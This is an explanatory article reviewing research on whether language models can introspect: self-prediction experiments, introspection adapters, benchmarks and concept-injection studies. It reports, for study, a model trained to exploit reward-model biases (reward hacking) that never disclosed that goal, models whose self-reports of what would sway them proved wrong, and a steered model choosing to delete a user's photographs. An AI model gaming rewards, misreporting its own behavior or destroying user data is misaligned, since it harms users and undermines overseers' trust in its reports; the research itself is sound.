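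The researchers then trained a single set of added weights, called an introspection adapter, to make any of these versions describe its own behavior. On versions not used to train the adapter, success rose to 38% for the smallest model and 77% for the largest. So the information was in the weights, but the models rarely expressed it without help. As with the second round of training on Macbeth and the others, it's hard to say whether the adapter improved the models' self-knowledge or added a separate mechanism that detects traces of fine-tuning.

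The adapter also helped models describe their behaviors more than the causes of those behaviors. One language model had learned dozens of behaviors that exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The language model reported 16 of 52 such behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the goal that connected them, which was to get high scores.

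Shenoy and colleagues also tested behaviors that the original model already had before the adapter's training began. The adapter named two such behaviors in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when researchers had added the same behaviors afterward. A model may therefore be less able to report dispositions from its original training, which users ask about with questions like "do you like risk?", than those researchers added in these experiments.

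## Can a model predict its own answer without writing it?

It is harder for a model to predict a single answer it has never given. Suppose a user starts a new conversation by offering a choice between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $110, and asks whether the model would gamble. The conversation contains no earlier gambles, and the model has not been trained on offers like this. It could still be right if it worked out internally what it would choose and reported that. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) calls this self-simulation.

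Binder and colleagues give the example of asking a model for the second letter of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". They suggest that a middle layer might compute "Fuji" and a later layer might pick out its second letter, so the model writes "u" without writing "Fuji" first.

A model that is free to reason in writing can appear to predict the second letter of its answer by writing "I would say Fuji" and then reading off the letter. Anyone who read that draft could give the same answer, so the model is again inferring from its own visible output. Experiments on self-simulation therefore forbid written reasoning.

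A draft can also be wrong, because the model writes it in response to a question about itself rather than the original question. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way around this, in which a model calls its own API, puts the original question to a fresh copy of itself and reads the reply. The paper presents this as a remedy for how badly models otherwise estimate what they would have decided in different circumstances. The method requires no self-knowledge, since an outside reader could send the same request.

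### Would the answer be an even number?

Binder and colleagues asked models about properties of their answers, because a model asked "what would you output given this prompt?" could have ignored the first part and answered the prompt. They asked whether the next number the model gave in a sequence would be even, whether its business advice would favor wealth, or what the second character of its answer would be. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the actual prompt, with the temperature at zero so that it always picked the most probable word, and compared its answer with the prediction.

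Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 correct predictions about itself. They trained on six datasets and tested on six others, so a model trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions might be tested on the same task with lists of animals. GPT-4o's average accuracy on the new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

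The improvement could have come from patterns in the examples, which another model could learn just as well. To check, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model.

| Whose answers | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

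Llama's 17-point advantage in predicting its own answers is striking because GPT-4o was the more capable model. Each of the two predicted its own answers better than the other did, so the advantage can't come from one model being better at the task in general. GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage (0.8 points).

The models also got better at predicting the probabilities of their different answers, even though the training data gave only each model's most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect predictor would give "a" a 70% chance of being the second character and "e" 30%, even though its training data would have included only "a". On lists of animals, training on its own answers cut the average gap between a model's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7. Training on another model's answers cut it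 only to 21.3.

### Changing the behavior without mentioning it

Training can store a description of a model's behavior that stays the same when the behavior changes. This was the worry about models that call themselves risk-seeking. Self-simulation should not have this problem, because the model works out its answer again each time.

Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples included questions about the model's own behavior. The fine-tuning changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts, and on those prompts its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

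Guo, Ruis and colleagues (*Introspective Coupling*, 2026) found a clearer effect, also without written reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. They based the correct explanations for training on the model's behavior before this training, and used a penalty to keep that behavior from changing. It still changed somewhat, so on some test questions the old and current behavior had different correct explanations. On those questions, the model's explanation matched its current behavior 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for judging the conduct of people posting on Reddit and 63% for predicting whether it would refuse a request.

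Without the penalty, the model's behavior drifted much further, and its explanations fitted the old behavior better than the new. Guo and colleagues found that the effect appeared only when at least about 70% of the training explanations were true of the model's current behavior, although a separate experiment on training speed didn't fit this rule.

They also trained the model on its hint questions together with answers to nonsense questions, without explanations for the nonsense questions. The model correctly explained its behavior on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. It couldn't have relied on general knowledge, because the nonsense questions have no correct answers. A model that had learned to explain itself but had not trained on the nonsense questions predicted the first model's answers only at chance.

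To look for self-simulation inside the model, Guo and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same hint but different answers and copied activations from one into the other, at one layer and one word position at a time. They scored each swap's effect on the model's answer and on its explanation, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model fully adopts the other question's output). The two scores correlated at 0.89, so swaps that changed the answer tended to change the explanation too. Some correlation is expected, since any change to how the model reads the question could affect both. But the correlation was only 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty, which suggests that training with the penalty led the explanations to reuse the computation behind the answers.

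### Long answers and unfamiliar questions

Binder and colleagues' models could not beat the rule of always guessing the most common answer on questions about longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. Self-simulation explains this, because a model has to produce its prediction in very few steps and can't compose a whole review internally in that time. The models also struggled to predict the third word of an answer. These were 2024 models, and newer ones could have a different limit.

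The skill didn't generalize far either. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, training consistently helped with only one task, predicting tokens, which closely resembles the training questions. The models did not clearly improve at coordinating with copies of themselves.

Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would change an answer under influence, for example when a user asked "Are you sure?". Of all their tests, this one comes closest to measuring a disposition. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o, trained on the same data, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

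### A benchmark without extra training

In March 2026 Naphade and colleagues tried to separate self-prediction from general knowledge and from written simulation. Their benchmark has 796 items in four tasks. They tested ten models on it without fine-tuning and told them not to reason in writing when predicting.

| Task | What the model has to do | Range of scores | Can it read its own output? |
|---|---|---|---|
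| Word prediction | Name a particular word of the answer it would give | 38% to 60% | No |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict what it will choose after reasoning | 54% to 70% | No |
| Prompt reconstruction | Pick which of several rewordings produced a response | 36% to 61% | Yes |
| Clues | Guess a secret word from clues it wrote earlier | 91% to 99% | Yes |

On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, that average covers all four tasks, and in two of them the model is reading its own output. A model may be good at decoding its own clues because they bring to mind the same words that led it to write them. That would give it an advantage over outside readers without any self-simulation.

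Word prediction is a better test, except for the first word, which a model could get right by ignoring the instruction and starting its answer. Binder and colleagues avoided this shortcut by asking about properties of the answer. Naphade and colleagues describe the task as covering the first ten words in their main text but only the first three in their appendix, so it's hard to know how much the shortcut matters.

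The dilemmas test whether a model can foresee a decision it will reach only after long reasoning. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas, kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed strongly, and got three sets of probabilities from each model: its choice after written reasoning, its immediate choice, and its prediction of what it would choose after reasoning. They compared them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

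KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as *q* departs from *p*. As an invented example, suppose a model picks option A 80% of the time after reasoning. If its immediate answer gives A 50%, the divergence is 0.19. If it predicts that it will pick A 70% of the time, the divergence is only 0.03.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer than the immediate answers to what the model chose after reasoning. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their own long-run behavior. A simpler explanation is that the prompt, which asked the model to predict the conclusion of a detailed, step-by-step analysis, may have led it to weigh the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of Qwen3-32B's internals fits this explanation. The model spread its attention over more of the text when predicting, which accounted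 for 23.9% of the shift in its answer at the layer they studied. They conjecture that this produces a broader analysis of the dilemma. More careful thought would bring the model's prediction closer to the answer it reaches after reasoning, whether or not it knows anything about itself. Asking the model what some other careful reasoner would conclude could test this explanation.

### Measuring self-prediction without asking where it comes from

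*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) counts a model's report as successful whenever it matches the model's behavior, whether the model used internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of language models. The model may also write a short justification before answering, so it can draft.

One of their examples shows how a draft misleads. Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times that, so their combined weight is 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, which is one pound too low. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time. Both had said beforehand that the note would not change their answers. GPT-5.5 wrote that it would still use the stated relationship and get 623. Claude Opus 4.7 also said no and was right, since it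 changed its answer in only 3 of 10 attempts. All three described what one should do with a misleading note, much as people explain their choices by what would plausibly influence anyone.

The benchmark has nine kinds of question. Its main measure is skill, which is the model's score minus the score of a fixed guess. If a model's answers change in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95 but has zero skill. Across 18 models, the highest average skill was +0.147 (DeepSeek-V3.1), out of a maximum of 1.

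Much of that measured skill may come from two of the nine tasks. In one, the model predicts its entire output, and in the other, it proposes an edit that would change its answer. The fixed guess scores zero on both, so any partial success counts as skill. The next table shows average skill for three open models before and after reinforcement learning on examples of all the question types. The last two columns exclude those two tasks.

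| Model | All nine, before | All nine, after | Other seven, before | Other seven, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | +0.092 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.108 | +0.120 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.080 | +0.127 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

On the other seven tasks, training brought the models only up to the level of a fixed guess. Some of the improvement came from learning to answer in the required format. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better self-reports account for 88% of Qwen's gain in raw score, but only 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's.

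Zeng and colleagues also had models predict how likely an edit was to change another model's answer. Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behavior better than the other did (0.129 against 0.067 for Qwen's behavior, and 0.125 against 0.085 for GPT-OSS's). But Qwen could beat Llama at predicting Llama. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

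### How much does written reasoning help?

Teaching a model to draft its answers first helps a little. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to estimate how likely an edit was to change its answer. One version gave only a probability, while another first wrote out the answers it would give with and without the edit. The AUROC for telling cases where the answer changed from cases where it didn't was 0.708 without drafting and 0.728 with it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.719 and 0.757. But the models trained to draft did worse on the full benchmark than before training, because they could no longer answer the other types of question properly. Turning on longer reasoning in existing models raised skill in some model families and lowered it in others.

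Written reasoning can also give a model an advantage that doesn't come from introspection. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations predict its decisions better than another model's explanations do, but they note that some models could have drawn on their own reasoning traces. Gemma 3, the only family they tested that doesn't reason in writing, still had a significant advantage, so at least part of the effect seems not to depend on written reasoning.

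### Does beating another model show self-knowledge?

Binder and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could catch up if it saw more examples of Llama's behavior. Its accuracy leveled off at 35.2%, with little improvement after 10,000 examples. This result covers only outsiders who learn from examples. An outsider could also run Llama on the prompt and look at the second letter of the reply. This outsider counts under Song and colleagues' definition, because running a short prompt takes about as much compute as asking the model to predict its result. Binder and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use.

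Similarity between models is a more serious problem for the interpretation. Lindsey describes work by other researchers who argue that models predict each other better the more alike they are in behavior or design, and who found no further benefit from being the same model. Llama resembles itself more than it resembles GPT-4o, so it would predict itself better than GPT-4o could even if nothing in it represented "Llama". Self-simulation would produce the same pattern, because a near-copy of Llama could run almost the same simulation. Lindsey thinks models do predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't require any explicit awareness of how they work. When a model gives the second letter of "Fuji", for example, it may just be completing a sentence and spelling the result, without the word "you" in the question affecting its answer.

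Whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself also seems to depend on how arbitrary the predicted behavior is. *Would this change your answer?* asks models about edits to real prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small function in 26 of 30 attempts when its inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Trained models predicted the effects of such edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcript. A careful reader can often guess whether a suggestive name will mislead a model, just as GPT-4o could guess when Llama would back down, but no reader can guess a model's answer to a nonsense question. The evidence for self-simulation is strongest for such arbitrary answers and weakest for questions about what sways the model.

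Predicting a single answer also doesn't reveal a tendency. To report through self-simulation that it would accept eight of ten gambles, a model would have to simulate ten offers and count the acceptances before replying. If it wrote the ten choices down first, it would again be inferring the rate from its own visible outputs. Lindsey mentions a related test in which models did barely better than chance at predicting which of two equally applicable rules they would follow. Even when Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions, the models predicted their own rates with only moderate accuracy. A model may be able to report a preference that training has put into its weights without any simulation. Self-simulation itself works best for a short answer to an exact prompt, which is also the case where a developer can most easily run the prompt and check the answer.

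## Can a model report an internal state that its words do not show?

When a model predicts its own answer, it works from a prompt that anyone can read, and a similar enough model can often make the same prediction. To give a model something to report that no reader of the conversation could know, an experimenter has to change the model's internal state without changing the text.

Researchers can test whether a model can report an internal state that its words do not show by using concept injection, which changes the model's activations without changing the text it receives. Suppose two copies of a model receive the same conversation, and the experimenter adds a pattern for "bread" to the activations of one of them. If only the altered copy reports that something has happened to it, it can't have learned this from the conversation. It could still have learned it from its own answer, which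 the injection may also have changed, so researchers have had to look closely at what the model writes before it reports the change.

### The detection experiment

Lindsey made his patterns from 50 random words. For each word, he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words, which left roughly the part specific to bread. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added a word's pattern to the activations, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the answer.

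Another model graded the answers. An answer succeeded only if it was coherent, said yes, and then named the concept. Requiring the yes first excludes answers inferred from visible text. In one trial, Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, and Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything. It then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. This answer failed because the model had correctly inferred the cause from a strange word in its own text, as any reader could have.

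Under these rules, Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It usually missed weaker injections, while stronger ones could make it write about the injected concept instead of answering the question. After a strong injection of "vegetables", it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". None of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials with no injection.

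These rates make a yes far more informative than a no. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections, never raises a false alarm, and receives an injection in half of 100 trials. All 10 of its yes answers are correct, but 40 of its 90 no answers (44%) are wrong.

The model also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers seemed to reflect the injected concept.

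### Ways to say yes without noticing anything

Naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection, because adding a pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread even without introspection. Morris and Plunkett, who named the problem of causal bypassing, argue in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that the model's "yes" when asked whether a pattern was injected is more informative. A pattern for bread is unrelated to the idea of being injected, so it's hard to see how it could produce the "yes" except through the altered internal state.

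A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post pointed out that an injection could lead a model to say yes even if the model had not detected it. A playwright who has bet $1,000 that he can work the word "aardvark" into his play might write a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether she feels anything. He has her say yes so that she can then say she sees an aardvark. An injection might likewise incline a model to mention bread, and saying yes would be the easiest way to do that. Morris and Plunkett accepted the objection and added a note to their post.

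Lindsey responded by changing the question so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which meant it could mention bread after either answer. It still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, with a prompt that rewarded detection but penalized any mention of a concept. Both still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms.

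An injection could also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The study of Gemma and Qwen found that, in Gemma, pushing from one concept toward another and pushing the opposite way both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts. A single "yes" direction in the activations could not explain this, because at most one of two opposite pushes would trigger detection. The researchers traced detection to internal features that make the model answer no by default. Other features suppress these when any of many different kinds of injection disturbs the activations.

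This default seems to come from later training. Gemma's base version reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and in 42% of trials that didn't. OLMo could tell the two kinds of trial apart only after training on which of two answers people prefer.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* used a test in which neither a bias toward yes nor the model's own writing could easily explain a correct answer. The model saw ten labeled words, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first piece of text it produced, so it had no earlier part of its answer to read, and a bias toward yes wouldn't help it pick the right label.

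| Model | Picks the right word out of ten after an injection | Correctly answers "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The researchers also tried replacing a word in the text with the name of the concept and injecting nothing, and the models rarely picked it out. So noticing an odd word in the text doesn't explain the result.

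The scores are inflated, though, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials. Some results were also much worse than the averages. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At each model's best layer, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama detected 32%, counting only answers coherent enough to grade. Neither model reported an injection in 30 to 50 trials without one. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 13%.

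The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Three quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The others also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had some access to the content of an injection, a wrong guess should at least resemble it, as "river" resembles "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was.

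The timing of Qwen's answers supports this. The model often committed to yes or no with its first word. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald also tested Qwen with the injection stopped before it began to answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but when the injection was in the later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often. Much of its success at naming concepts therefore came from the injection affecting the words as Qwen wrote them.

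In the other experiment, the researchers edited the model's own earlier turn, replacing its usual acknowledgment of the instructions, "Ok.", with the concept, such as "Bread." Without an injection, neither model ever took the stray word as a sign of one. With an injection, the word helped them name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection. In one of Qwen's layers, correct naming rose from 6% to 24%. The models seem to use an internal signal to decide whether something happened, and partly the visible text to decide what it was, which puts them in a similar position to the students who had unknowingly swallowed a stimulant.

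The evidence for the internal signal is weaker than the lack of false alarms suggests, because Lederman and Mahowald found that injections make a model more willing to agree with strange claims that resemble the question of whether it received an injection. At many layers, an injected model said that *another* model had received an injection about as often as it said this of itself, though it had no evidence about the other model. Even at the layers with the clearest difference, at one setting Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates stayed below the rate at which it reported its own injections.

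In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the gap between a model's reports about itself and its reports about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this reading after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself also lowered its reports. The prompt about the other model was also long, so its length may have caused much of the gap.

### Clues in the question

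Singh and colleagues examined a different group of experiments, in which the text contains more information than it seems to. In one, earlier researchers computed a score from Llama's activations as it read sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and sorted the sentences into two groups by score. These researchers then showed Llama some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. Llama did better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

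Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numerical codes for the words, before the model had processed them. It did at least as well as Llama, so the labels could be recovered from the sentences alone. They also built a version in which the score was still a fixed function of Llama's activations but no longer tracked the meaning of the sentences, and Llama's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

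In a second task, models had to report how strongly their activations favored a fact they knew (Paris is the capital of France) over a false claim in the prompt (that it is Rome). Gemma 3 27B chose the correct level out of three 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the two names (such as "Paris" and "Rome") was right 55% of the time.

Singh and colleagues accept that injection experiments avoid this problem, because the text contains nothing to find, but they object to the conclusion that models recognize an *injection*. To test this, they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both repeated Lindsey's result, often reported these as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues offered "the text was manipulated" as a third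 answer, Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

So these models' reports of an injected thought may indicate only that something is odd. That doesn't account for the results of the ordinary injection trials, where nothing in the text was odd. A model could also detect a real internal state without identifying its source, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. But a developer couldn't tell from such a report whether the model was describing its own activations or a strange prompt that the developer could have read.

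Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found the same confusion with pictures. They showed Gemma-3-27B a blank gray image, injected a concept, and asked what it saw and whether it detected a thought. It named the concept as a thought, without claiming to see it, in 35% of trials, and reported a thought in only 3 of 972 trials without an injection. The four other models the researchers could compare named the concept no more often than when asked for the first word that came to mind.

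Gemma's low false-alarm rate depended on the prompt's wording. With a reworded prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. Anyone looking at the pictures could have made these associations, so Gemma was again describing its input and calling it a thought. It also made the opposite mistake. When the injection was twice as strong, it said it could *see* the injected concept in 51% of trials.

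### A state that changes choices but not reports

The most direct way to measure how much a report depends on visible text is to have the model reread its own words without the internal state that shaped them. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, did this with a pattern that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other feelings. He injected the pattern while models wrote answers to neutral tasks, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. In one condition, he injected it again as the model reread the task and its answer, and in the other, the model reread the same words without the injection. Any difference between the two reports must come from the internal state.

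He tested 108 combinations of three emotions, three small models, three ways of asking and four strengths. He found only two trials, each from a different combination, in which the model named the emotion correctly with the injection but not from the text alone. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. Leaving the injection on while the models answered made little difference.

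The state was nevertheless present, and it affected behavior. A simple classifier distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy using activations at the start of the report. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain pattern and 16% to 29% under the sadness pattern. After a little fine-tuning, the smaller models could report the state on every new task, so they had the information but didn't use it when asked.

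The models also failed to infer the state from their own words, although the self-perception hypothesis suggests they would. The words did contain clues, since an unaltered model recognized the injected emotion when Ferrara presented the altered answers as a passage someone else had written. But when asked about itself after reading the same answers, the model almost always reported nothing.

Models may fail to report these states partly because they were trained to deny having them. In Gemma 3 27B, removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection of injected concepts from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. But Ferrara also tested versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to stop denying feelings, and they didn't name the pain either. His models were smaller than Lindsey's, so newer and larger ones might do better.

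### Do the report and the behavior share a cause?

Even a consistently accurate report might come from the text and not from the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained small models to read a passage and then report the activation of a single internal unit, which the researchers could measure exactly. The models became accurate on new passages. The researchers then changed the activation while the model was running. For units in the later layers, and for words well before the question, the reports didn't follow the change. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other signals that usually accompanied it.

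Training on the replaced numbers fixed much of the problem, and the reports then followed both natural and altered values. The skill didn't carry over to units or layers left out of training.

A preference is harder to replace than a number, so researchers can compare the parts of a model that matter for choosing with those that matter for reporting, as Atkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026. The two sets of parts overlapped more in the models that described their trained preferences accurately.

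To check that this overlap had real effects, Atkinson and colleagues ranked the added weights by their importance for choosing, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the model's reporting came back. They then repeated the test with the two tasks swapped. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer weights to recover the same share of the effect. In those models, the weights important for each task were concentrated at layer 38 of 64. In models with inaccurate reports, importance for reporting still peaked at layer 38, but importance for choosing peaked at layer 49.

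This approach would be useful for testing the self-perception hypothesis, because researchers can apply it without knowing what a report says or whether it is true. If a model called itself risk-seeking because it had read eight gambles in its context, the report should depend heavily on the mechanisms that read those earlier turns, and less on the mechanisms that make it gamble. Atkinson and colleagues didn't test this, since their models never had their choices in context. They warn that low overlap isn't strong evidence against a report, and that a model with an accurate report but little overlap might have produced it through a process unconnected to the decision.

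### From a passing state to a disposition

Atkinson and colleagues studied lasting preferences, although they had trained these into the models. The injection experiments concern states that last for a single answer, and detecting an injected thought about bread doesn't help a model report whether it prefers risk.

The likely mechanism of detection also seems unsuited to reporting a disposition. Lindsey suggests that models may have something like an anomaly detector, which responds when activations differ from what the model would expect in context. That would fit the models that notice an injection and guess "apple". But a stable taste for risk isn't an anomaly, because it is part of how the model normally responds to every offer. Such a detector might detect a researcher's sudden push toward gambling but miss the same tendency if the model had always had it. This would fit the weaker results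 of introspection adapters on behaviors that a model already had.
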